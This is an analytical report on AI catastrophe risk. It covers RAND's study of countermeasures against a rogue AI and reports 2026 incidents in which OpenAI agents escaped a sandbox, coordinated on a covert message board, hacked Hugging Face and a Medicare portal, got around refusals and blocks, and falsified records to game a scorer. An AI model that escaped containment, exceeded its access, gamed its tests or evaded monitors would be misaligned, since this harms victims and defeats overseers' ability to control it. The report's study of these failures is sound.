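With invented values of 50% for *t* and 5% for *c*, raising *a* from 80% to 95% cuts the risk of takeover from 10% to 2.5% and raises the risk of misuse from 4% to 4.75%. Misuse becomes the larger risk, but the total falls from 14% to 7.25%. Better alignment increases the total only if *c* is greater than *t*, that is, if an AGI is more dangerous when it obeys people than when it doesn't. The trade-off can therefore change which risk ranks first without being a reason to stop work on alignment.

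Some critics deny that misaligned AGI is as dangerous as often claimed. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that a moderate amount of power may serve most goals as well as an extreme amount. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that many goals have no natural limit, and that a far superior AGI would lose very little by taking over. They admit that an AGI with limited goals might be misaligned without posing much risk of takeover.

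Others deny that alignment must make misuse easier, since whether it does depends on whose goals the AGI serves. An AGI that served everyone's interests would refuse to help one person dominate the rest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this is possible in principle. They also mention an AGI that keeps its original goals and doesn't follow its owner's later wishes. This would frustrate a long plan for seizing power, although the AGI might become misaligned as people's goals changed.

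They are less hopeful about the methods developers use today. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. This makes models more helpful, including to people who want to do harm. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, and anyone who can retrain a model can remove them cheaply. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that their variant, in which an AI model provides the feedback, makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

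The trade-off between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse is weakest for ordinary users, because a company can train its model to refuse their harmful requests, and that training is itself a form of alignment. It is strongest for the company's leaders, or for anyone who steals the model, because they decide what it refuses. Better alignment methods don't solve that problem, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look mainly to good governance to address it.

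### Does the fear of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics object to comparing such outcomes at all, because attention and money spent on hypothetical disasters cannot go to people whom AI is harming now. The *Nature* editorial that Price criticised took this view. Chin cites work that would prioritise the risks of more limited software over those of a hypothetical superintelligence.

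Some prominent people may rank present harms below existential risks. Kasirzadeh quotes a 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, were not as "existentially serious" as his own. This is one scientist's view, and it doesn't show that anyone lost funding or legal protection as a result.

Other evidence suggests that present harms still get attention alongside existential risks. AI Impacts found that researchers were more concerned about false information than about badly set goals, and the UK's Chronic Risks Analysis covers present harms but not loss of control. Grey and Segerie report that in a 2025 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, none of the seven AI companies scored above a D for their planning against existential risks. The institute may grade harshly, but companies with grades this low are unlikely to be neglecting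 everything else to prevent extinction.

This evidence shows where attention goes now, but not where it would have gone if nobody had talked about extinction. A stronger test would check whether governments or funders cut their work on present harms after they took up catastrophic ones. Some work also addresses both kinds of harm. Kasirzadeh points out that efforts to make models easier to interpret began with concerns such as bias and developed into methods for examining advanced systems for signs of danger. If small harms do accumulate into large ones, work on the two compete even less.

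The following table compares takeover with the four other outcomes. The scores out of ten are Martin's and can't be converted into the percentages in the first row.

| Outcome | Probability | Severity | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI takeover | Tournament forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100: 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (experts on AI) | Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung: loss of control over the future, perhaps extinction | Bostrom: no; Gruetzemacher: sometimes, with defences built in advance |
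| Permanent dictatorship | Martin: 2 to 3 out of 10 | Martin: 4 to 6 out of 10 | Martin: some dissent would survive, but the regime could far outlast earlier ones |
| Engineered pandemic | Martin: 5 out of 10 | Martin: 8 out of 10 | Grey and Segerie: catastrophes short of extinction usually allow recovery; Martin: harder if the weapons remain widespread |
| Gradual disempowerment | Martin: 6 out of 10 | Martin: 4 out of 10; Kulveit and colleagues: existential | Kulveit and colleagues: perhaps not, once people have lost their influence |
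| Vast suffering | Martin: 2 out of 10 | Martin: 8 out of 10; Grey and Segerie: could exceed all suffering in history | Martin: possibly, if the ideology behind it fades |

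## RAND's study of last-resort countermeasures

Whether an AGI takeover is worse than a dictatorship or a pandemic depends partly on whether people could still stop the AGI after losing control of it. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Vox that people who discuss such scenarios "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three of those options: setting off nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics, shutting down the global internet, and releasing AI tools to fight the escaped AI.

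Vermeer calls such a system a rogue AI, meaning one that operates outside human control and in ways its developers and users did not intend. A misaligned AGI fits this definition, but a rogue AI doesn't have to be an AGI. He considers only the most extreme incidents, in which the AI has spread around the world or is about to, and the authorities have established that it will probably cause a catastrophe very soon. The AI in these incidents can act in the physical world as well as online, and it can survive without human maintenance. People would be trying to prevent what Stix and colleagues call strict loss of control.

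Vermeer chose the three options because each might reach the whole world, and because the United States might be able to carry them out alone and at short notice. These criteria exclude much of what a government would try first, such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to a data centre. He also leaves out attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI. His results therefore don't show that every response would fail, and he thinks the omitted measures are probably critical to any overall strategy.

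The study is preliminary, and Vermeer ran no experiments or simulations. For each option, he asked what would have to be true for it to work and judged from published research how realistic that was.

### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear explosion in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. The standard estimate for the strongest field is 50,000 volts per metre, so a wire one centimetre long would pick up

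50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts,

which could permanently damage small electronic components.

Buildings weaken the pulse considerably. Metal walls without windows cut the field to a tenth, which would leave 50 volts in the same wire. Concrete and masonry also give some protection. Large data centres, probably the main targets, may be especially well shielded. Vermeer concludes that the only way to know how much damage a pulse would do would be to set one off.

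The strongest part of the pulse also covers a fairly small area. One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds 75% of its maximum over only about 100,000. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. As an extreme example, he considers a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land:

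15 million / 100,000 = 150 explosions.

By the same reasoning, covering all the land would take 1,500 explosions, even if no two areas overlapped. They would also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one.

A government would need far fewer nuclear weapons if it only had to hit particular data centres. But if it knew which ones to hit, it would have less need for nuclear weapons, because it could probably cut off the data centres' power instead and do much less damage to everyone else.

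Other nuclear powers might retaliate, since an American attack on their infrastructure would look like the start of a nuclear war. The United States would have to convince them very quickly that it wasn't, perhaps before they had seen any evidence of a rogue AI. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold, especially if the attack had to be worldwide.

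### Shutting down the internet

A rogue AI might use the internet to copy itself and coordinate the copies, so an internet shutdown could slow it down. Vermeer considers three ways to cause one: interfering with the system that routes data between networks, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting cables and exchange points.

Disabling the directory might be the easiest option for the United States, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters there. But many other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. The directory also exists for people's convenience, and Vermeer doubts that a capable AI would depend on it. Interfering with routing would require control of nearly all the large companies that carry the world's internet traffic, and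 most of them are probably outside the United States.

Disconnecting the hardware would be more thorough, but there is too much of it. The world has more than 1,000 internet exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Shutting down the busiest sites might disrupt most traffic without stopping the rest. Vermeer says that almost every country would have to agree, and then thousands of people at hundreds of sites would have to disconnect cables.

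Engineers built the internet to keep working when parts of it fail, which would help a rogue AI as much as anyone else. Banks, emergency services, traffic control and the armed forces all rely on the internet, so shutting it down would do serious harm. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete it, and organise that work without the internet.

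### AI against AI

Vermeer describes two kinds of AI tool that might help against a rogue AI. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would multiply and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would search for the rogue AI and delete it.

To win, a hunter/killer AI might need as much independence as its opponent, and people might then lose control of it too. If developers restricted it to keep it safe, it might be too weak to win. They would have to build a powerful AI that stays under human control soon after somebody had failed to do so.

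But the defenders would have an important advantage, because they could give their AI whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to seize computing power from machines that other people were protecting. Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, though he calls them highly speculative.

### What Vermeer concludes

Governments could combine the options. Vermeer suggests using AI tools first, then an internet shutdown to limit any further spread, and nuclear pulses only as an absolute last resort. He warns that even this might not be enough, and he draws three conclusions:

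- Existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, so researchers need to look for better ones.
- Governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, because acting alone at short notice is risky and probably insufficient.
- Since there may be no effective remedy, it is all the more important to prevent such a crisis.

Vermeer gives good reasons to think the known countermeasures are unreliable, but he doesn't show that recovery is impossible. His conclusion is therefore weaker than the third premise of the argument for ranking AGI first, which says that nothing anyone does afterwards can correct the harm.

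The ranking doesn't need the stronger claim, though. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI tools have a 30% chance of stopping a rogue AI, an internet shutdown 20% and nuclear pulses 10%. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one option works is

1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 50%.

If there is also a 50% chance that the authorities notice the danger in time, the overall chance of success is 25%, far below the 97.5% needed for the pandemic and AGI to rank equally in the earlier invented example. Even 25% is optimistic, because an AI capable of defeating one countermeasure would probably be good at defeating the others.

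### Why correction might fail

Vermeer assumes that the authorities know what they are facing, but they might find out too late. Another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear consensus on which abilities or warning signs to look for. Detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. If an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, containment may not work. If the number of copies doubled every day, for example, a week's delay would multiply it by 128.

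Officials may also hesitate when they can see that something is wrong. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises in which senior German, Dutch and French officials faced a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using an AI model. The officials had to rely on the developer's own account of the model's risks. They also had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding, and a rogue AI would be a much less familiar problem than criminals.

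A government might also blame the wrong attacker. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote, reports on four two-hour exercises that used a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The 50 participants played senior US officials advising the president. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

In the first half of the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents with unknown motives carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

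The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly, and a government could hardly do both at once. But they identified some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure, isolating suspect data centres and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

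These exercises are useful evidence of how informed people might reason in such a crisis, but they can't show whether a response would succeed. Participants thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but the organisers had decided in advance how far it had spread.

If the authorities do manage to contain an AI, some copies may survive. Gruetzemacher therefore treats containment and "threat neutralization" as separate steps. If people restore power and networks while the threat remains, they are roughly back where they started. Suppose they have a 99.9% chance of finding and deleting each copy, independently of the others. With 1,000 copies, the chance of deleting all of them is

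0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%,

and with 10,000 copies it is less than 0.01%. Replacing the affected infrastructure would be much safer, but Gruetzemacher doubts that any society would do so unless the disaster had come close to destroying it.

People also depend on much of the same infrastructure as the AI. In all four Robot Insurgency exercises, players wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but thought the US government had little ability to do it. Players in one exercise pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the communications they needed to organise a response. Gruetzemacher expects that an emergency shutdown of electricity would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water.

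A countermeasure could therefore do as much harm as the AI, especially if the alarm turned out to be false. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a real rogue AI will kill all 8 billion people unless a countermeasure stops it, and that the countermeasure kills 1 billion people whether or not the threat is real. Let *q* be the probability that the threat is real and *r* the chance that the countermeasure works against it. Doing nothing leaves an average of 8 × (1 − *q*) billion survivors, and acting leaves 7 × (1 − *q* + *qr*) billion. Acting saves more people when

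7*qr* > 1 − *q*.

The next table shows how likely the threat has to be before acting is better. The last column repeats the calculation for a countermeasure that kills only 1 million people.

| Chance that the countermeasure works | Threshold if it kills 1 billion | Threshold if it kills 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22% | 0.025% |
| 20% | 42% | 0.06% |
| 5% | 74% | 0.25% |

Using an unreliable and very destructive countermeasure requires strong evidence that the threat is real, and gathering that evidence gives the AI more time to spread. Vermeer also raises a problem the formula omits, which is that a nuclear pulse might weaken people more than it weakens the AI, leaving them less able to fight back than if they had done nothing.

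### Could preparation make recovery possible?

Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's study, is more hopeful. His framework, introduced earlier, relies on defences built in advance to make otherwise impossible recoveries possible, though extremely costly. The two disagree less than this suggests, because Vermeer asks what the United States could do alone at short notice, while Gruetzemacher asks what governments could do after long preparation. Gruetzemacher also builds on earlier work that Vermeer co-wrote about defending against a superintelligence.

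The framework distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance. In an accident, AI systems might compete for electricity faster than people can intervene. Disconnecting them would stop this, so Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. Companies and governments could install these now with fairly little political difficulty. An AI that resists would adapt to each measure, so officials would have to escalate step by step and keep every restriction in place until they verified that the threat was gone.

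Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they affect. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data centre, which is closer in scale to the agent incidents of 2026 than to Vermeer's scenario. Class 1 restricts computing, networks or robots more widely, and class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power. As a rough rule, officials should use a class of measures only when the incident's damage is about as large as the damage the measures would cause. He adds that officials could disrupt an AI without shutting down the whole internet, though the AI would probably continue to spread.

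Under this rule, a government that makes shutdowns less harmful can justify acting earlier. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing food supplies, medical supply chains and backup power to reduce that harm. In the invented example, if a countermeasure has a 20% chance of working and such preparations cut its death toll from 1 billion to 1 million, the probability at which acting becomes better falls from 42% to 0.06%. A government that followed the lower threshold would also act on many more false alarms, so it would need to count the economic and political harm they cause as well as the deaths.

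Gruetzemacher expects preparation to deter an AI from attempting a takeover, because the AI would be less certain of winning. But deterrence works only on an AI that has something to lose by failing. Gruetzemacher accepts that a system might take significant risks if it knew its developers were about to replace it.

The framework allows for a superintelligent AI, as long as the AI can't break physical or mathematical laws. Its examples go further and assume that systems that are secure today would withstand a superintelligence, which is the weakest part of the case. Encryption may be mathematically unbreakable, but people still have to write the software correctly and protect the keys, and an AI could manipulate those people. Gruetzemacher also leaves detection, verification and international coordination for later work, although participants in RAND's exercises had trouble with all three.

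Better defences would reduce the risk of misuse as well as the risk of takeover. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post responding to a RAND paper on infrastructure, points out that defences able to stop a misaligned superintelligence would also stop one that obeys a terrorist, a rogue state or a company trying to seize power. Alignment, by contrast, tends to reduce only the risk of takeover.

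Somani and colleagues assume a less capable AI. It is autonomous and general-purpose, and human oversight fails to constrain it, but people may still be able to contain it if they detect it early. They recommend that governments and developers agree on warning signs, and that developers set rules for when to raise the alarm, practise using them, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. These steps are sensible against a system of limited ability, but if Bostrom is right about the treacherous turn, the AI may show no early warning signs.

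### The case for ordinary resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumption behind Vermeer's scenario. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect people and organisations to remain in control of it. They don't believe there will be a sudden takeoff, and they consider the usual idea of "superintelligent" AI incoherent.

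Their main reason is that society takes a long time to adopt a new technology. Electricity brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. Safety rules slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. Slow adoption gives people time to learn from smaller failures. For example, new limits on trading, including circuit breakers, followed the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading probably played a part.

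Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic risk. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of the same argument, Narayanan says of society's preparedness, "We have work to do but we're on track." This is much more optimistic than Vermeer's conclusion, but it concerns AI that remains a tool. Neither view is much help in judging how society would cope with the kind of AI the other is about.

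If we could be certain that Narayanan and Kapoor are right about AI's abilities, there would be no reason to rank a misaligned AGI first. But they say they are describing the median outcome and can't be sure of it. Someone who ranks AGI first could agree with them about the median, because the argument already assumes that a catastrophe is unlikely. To refute it, Narayanan and Kapoor would need to show that the worst outcomes are extremely improbable, and they deliberately avoid estimating probabilities. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes their forecast, arguing against their view of superintelligence and the idea that people can control advanced AI without aligning it.

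The disagreement affects what governments should do now. Vermeer's emphasis on prevention could support strict limits on AI development, although he doesn't evaluate any particular policy. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) introduces the essay in which they develop this objection. The writer Stephen Downes, who doesn't really agree with the essay, lists its three complaints about extraordinary measures: they respond to expected rather than actual harms, they restrict people who aren't directly responsible, and they bypass normal government processes.

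The last two complaints would apply strongly to a worldwide internet shutdown. The first is harder to accept when a catastrophe might leave no second chance. Governments could still ask for evidence from smaller failures before imposing severe restrictions.

Governments could also start with measures that are useful under either view of AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should give priority to avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. Backup communications, for instance, would help after a criminal cyberattack as well as in Vermeer's scenario. But how much a government should prepare depends on the kind of AI it expects to face. Three days of generator fuel would get a hospital through most power cuts, but not through a shutdown that has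 to last until every copy of a rogue AI is found.

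## The 2026 agent incidents and the developers' own risk ratings

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lost control of a large group of AI agents for almost two weeks. The agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. People stopped them and repaired most of the damage. The attack is the best real test so far of whether people can correct an AI failure after it happens. However, these agents were far weaker than the AI in Vermeer's scenario, and nobody has yet had to hunt for a rogue AI across the whole internet.

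### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what they could do. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began escaping on 8 July by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the supporting software. From 11 to 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of part of its network. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

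OpenAI then let three outside researchers read the agents' messages and reasoning. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

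Wijk and colleagues conclude that the hundreds of agents that attacked the company were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

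These agents were misaligned rather than malignant. Nobody had told them to attack anyone, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and other access that might be useful to the group, which fits the argument that access and control help with almost any goal.

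The attack is also evidence about whether many AIs with similar training would cooperate against people. The agents divided up the work, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. They also interfered with one another's work, and a few refused to take part. One wrote that the project was "clearly infrastructure hacking" and that it should not join. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's machines without permission, but carried on after a different agent posted its approval. The refusals are encouraging, but they did not stop the attack, because enough other agents continued.

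### A repair that lasted a day

The first signs had appeared two months earlier, in May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared software service. By 26 May some had used it to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

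On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. Staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. The staff shut it down, removed the access the agents had used, and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

Deleting the message board and fixing the software did not remove the agents' learned tendency to build such a board. OpenAI had trained the research model while unauthorised messages and internet access were available, and both cheating and secret communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

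Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a series of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The leaders who handled the July outage did not realise how much the messages between agents mattered, although colleagues had seen some of them in May. This counts against the view that partial failures will teach developers what they need to know. OpenAI's staff investigated a real warning and repaired the fault they found, but they treated it only as a security problem when it was also an alignment problem.

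### How the companies traced the attack

Hugging Face did better. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff caught the intrusion using an AI system that sorts security alerts. They then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours rather than the usual days. Commercial models refused to help because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. This modestly supports Vermeer's view that AI tools are the most promising countermeasure, though Hugging Face used AI to study the intruder rather than fight it.

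Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to a blog post by Dubach. This only partly explains why the attack ended, since many of the agents' runs had already stopped on 12 July for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. The remaining agents were also breaking into OpenAI's own research network until 19 July.

When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity by the company's own agents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored, compared findings with Hugging Face and realised that both companies were probably investigating the same incident. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people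 familiar with the investigation who say that OpenAI noticed well after the threat had ended and the FBI had learned of it.

Luck played a part in this. The agents' intrusion into OpenAI's network set off the alert of 19 July, but the intrusion contributed nothing to the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left that network alone, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection. It also helped that OpenAI had good records and, unlike a criminal group or a hostile state, was willing to admit responsibility.

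Shutting everything down took longer still. OpenAI's staff stopped the tests and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July they had reportedly shut down all work with that family of models, but they later found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI needed ten days from the first alert to do this on its own computers, which is a bad sign for plans to find every copy of an AI that has hidden itself around the world.

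### The Australian Medicare portal

Nobody knew it yet, but an OpenAI agent had already broken into a government website. On 18 June, while researching medical spending, the agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent reached some non-public files, but OpenAI said these held aggregate statistics and file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

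OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, while reviewing old runs after the attack on Hugging Face, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It told the Australian government 30 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a public inbox for security tips. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in November, adds that staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, did not see the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

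Australia's own systems had also failed to detect the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay but said the investigation would also ask why the government had missed the breach. The delay did little harm in this case, but earlier discovery might have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI would have had up to 23 days to act on the knowledge that one of its agents treated a refusal as an obstacle to get past.

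The next table counts days from the first unauthorised access, which was on 11 July for Hugging Face's main systems and 18 June for the Medicare portal.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Victim detects the breach | by 13 July (2 days) | never; learned of it from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI detects a problem | 19 July (8 days) | 11 August (54 days) |
| OpenAI identifies its agents as the likely source | 20 July (9 days) | 11 August (54 days) |
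| Containment | Hugging Face cuts access on 13 July (2 days); OpenAI shuts down the last version of the model on 29 July (18 days) | no sign of continuing access; work to secure the portal under way by 14 September (88 days) |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July (9 days) | 10 September (84 days) |
| Public disclosure | Hugging Face on 16 July (5 days); OpenAI on 21 July (10 days) | 24 September (14 weeks) |

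### Why slow correction was good enough

Let *d* be the time people need to detect a problem, *c* the time they need to contain it, and *h* the time before the harm becomes irreversible. Correction works only if

*d* + *c* < *h*.

In the Medicare case, *d* + *c* was about three months, which was still fast enough because the agent did nothing that got worse with time. Hugging Face could rebuild its machines and change its passwords. A small part of the harm may have been irreversible, since agents copied some private test data into a public dataset, and deleting the published copy doesn't ensure that nobody else has kept one.

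A more capable system could make *h* much shorter. OpenAI could end its incident by shutting down the agents' runs because the models were on its own computers. It could not do the same to an AI that had copied itself to computers outside the company's control, which is roughly where Vermeer's study starts. Neither incident shows whether people could still recover from that situation.

A more capable system could also make *d* longer. OpenAI's agents wrote their plans in their chains of thought, the working notes that a model produces before it acts. The company has software that scans these notes for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the test favoured the software because OpenAI had improved its ability to spot such behaviour after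 studying the attack.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify their records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they assessed contained successful falsifications, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All of these were small in scale and were meant to fool the scorer, not human overseers. But OpenAI now relies most on monitors that read transcripts, and more skilled falsification would weaken that safeguard.

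These agents misbehaved early and got caught, unlike an AI making Bostrom's treacherous turn. One would expect an agent whose run will end within days to act early, since it has nothing to gain by waiting. The incidents therefore can't show whether a system with longer-lasting goals would wait.

The known incidents are also a biased sample, because people can study only the incidents they find. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching billions of old runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the company is now checking tests back to November 2025, so the number of known cases may grow.

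### Useful warnings or shrinking margins?

OpenAI calls the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot", and there is evidence that the company learned from it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said OpenAI would now tell victims at once, even if it did not yet understand what had happened. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests. After another agent hacked a New South Wales government system, the company alerted the state within 48 hours, compared with 84 days in the Medicare case.

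Staff must also pause the activity behind a very serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, the people on call had let the test continue. These changes reduce *d* and *c*, and they are the kind of trial-and-error learning that Christiano expected.

The New South Wales case also supports the gloomier reading. OpenAI had spent more than two months strengthening its safeguards but still did not prevent the breach, though it reported this one much faster. One of the three investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the July attack a major warning shot that might be the last one people get. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including ones anyone can download, to have similar abilities soon. Some agents will then run on computers that no developer is watching.

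Both readings can be true. People can get faster at detecting and containing misbehaviour while AI gets faster at causing irreversible harm, and the risk depends on which changes more quickly. Three breaches by one company's agents within about four months are too few to show which does. They do weaken the claim that warnings make no difference, since OpenAI responded by stopping some of its most valuable work. They are also evidence against any plan that depends on people interpreting an early warning correctly the first time.

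### What "very low" and "low" mean

Developers also publish their own risk ratings. Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany its new models, rated the risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The rating rose, but neither word is a probability, so a reader would have to choose a number to use either one in an expected-harm calculation.

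A system card also covers a single model, while the argument for ranking AGI first concerns everything that developers will build. Suppose a "very low" risk means one chance in 1,000 per model, and the industry releases 30 such models in a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3%.

A series of honest "very low" ratings could add up to a total risk that few people would call low. But if "very low" means one in a million, the total for the year is only 0.003%.

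After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to break into infrastructure during the same hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get. A risk rating based on the public product might therefore have been accurate without showing what the models did with fewer safeguards. The model behind the attack was never going to be released, so a rating issued at release would not have covered it.

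Developers can also search records of past activity for misbehaviour. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breaches of the country's government websites. This is useful evidence, but it covers one kind of target and depends on Anthropic recognising a breach in its own records.

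The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is a good example of an outside check on a developer and of the limits of such a check. They spent six days at OpenAI and read raw transcripts that outsiders would not normally see. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. Because there was so much material, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models.

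They also admit that concern about future access affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. If their report caused OpenAI too much trouble, other developers might not invite inspectors in after the next incident. They stand by their conclusions, but an inspector who needs an invitation is in a weaker position than one with a legal right of entry.

METR wants independent researchers to look for the underlying causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder. They would ask whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedy would work. METR accepts that a full investigation might take weeks or months, which is quick enough to improve the next model but too slow to help during an emergency.

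### Acting before the harm

OpenAI stopped some of its work before a full investigation. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold while staff tested safeguards on smaller ones. The company said this came at significant cost. *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, from the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, reports that OpenAI also postponed the launch of a new model over safety concerns a few days after the Medicare breach became public.

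All of these pauses followed a failure. In September OpenAI proposed acting earlier, with safety cases completed before frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting. The aim is for the developer to show that a run is safe, rather than for others to show that it is dangerous. Doing this before training makes sense because the first unauthorised messages appeared during training, long before anyone would have assessed a finished product.

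A safety case can still be wrong. OpenAI had tested and approved its sandbox, and a safety case written in June would presumably have relied on it, but the agents then got out through flaws nobody had known about. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg warned about this kind of mistaken analysis. Safeguards that fail independently would help, because one unknown flaw couldn't then defeat the whole argument. Developers would also have to say in advance what evidence would make them stop.

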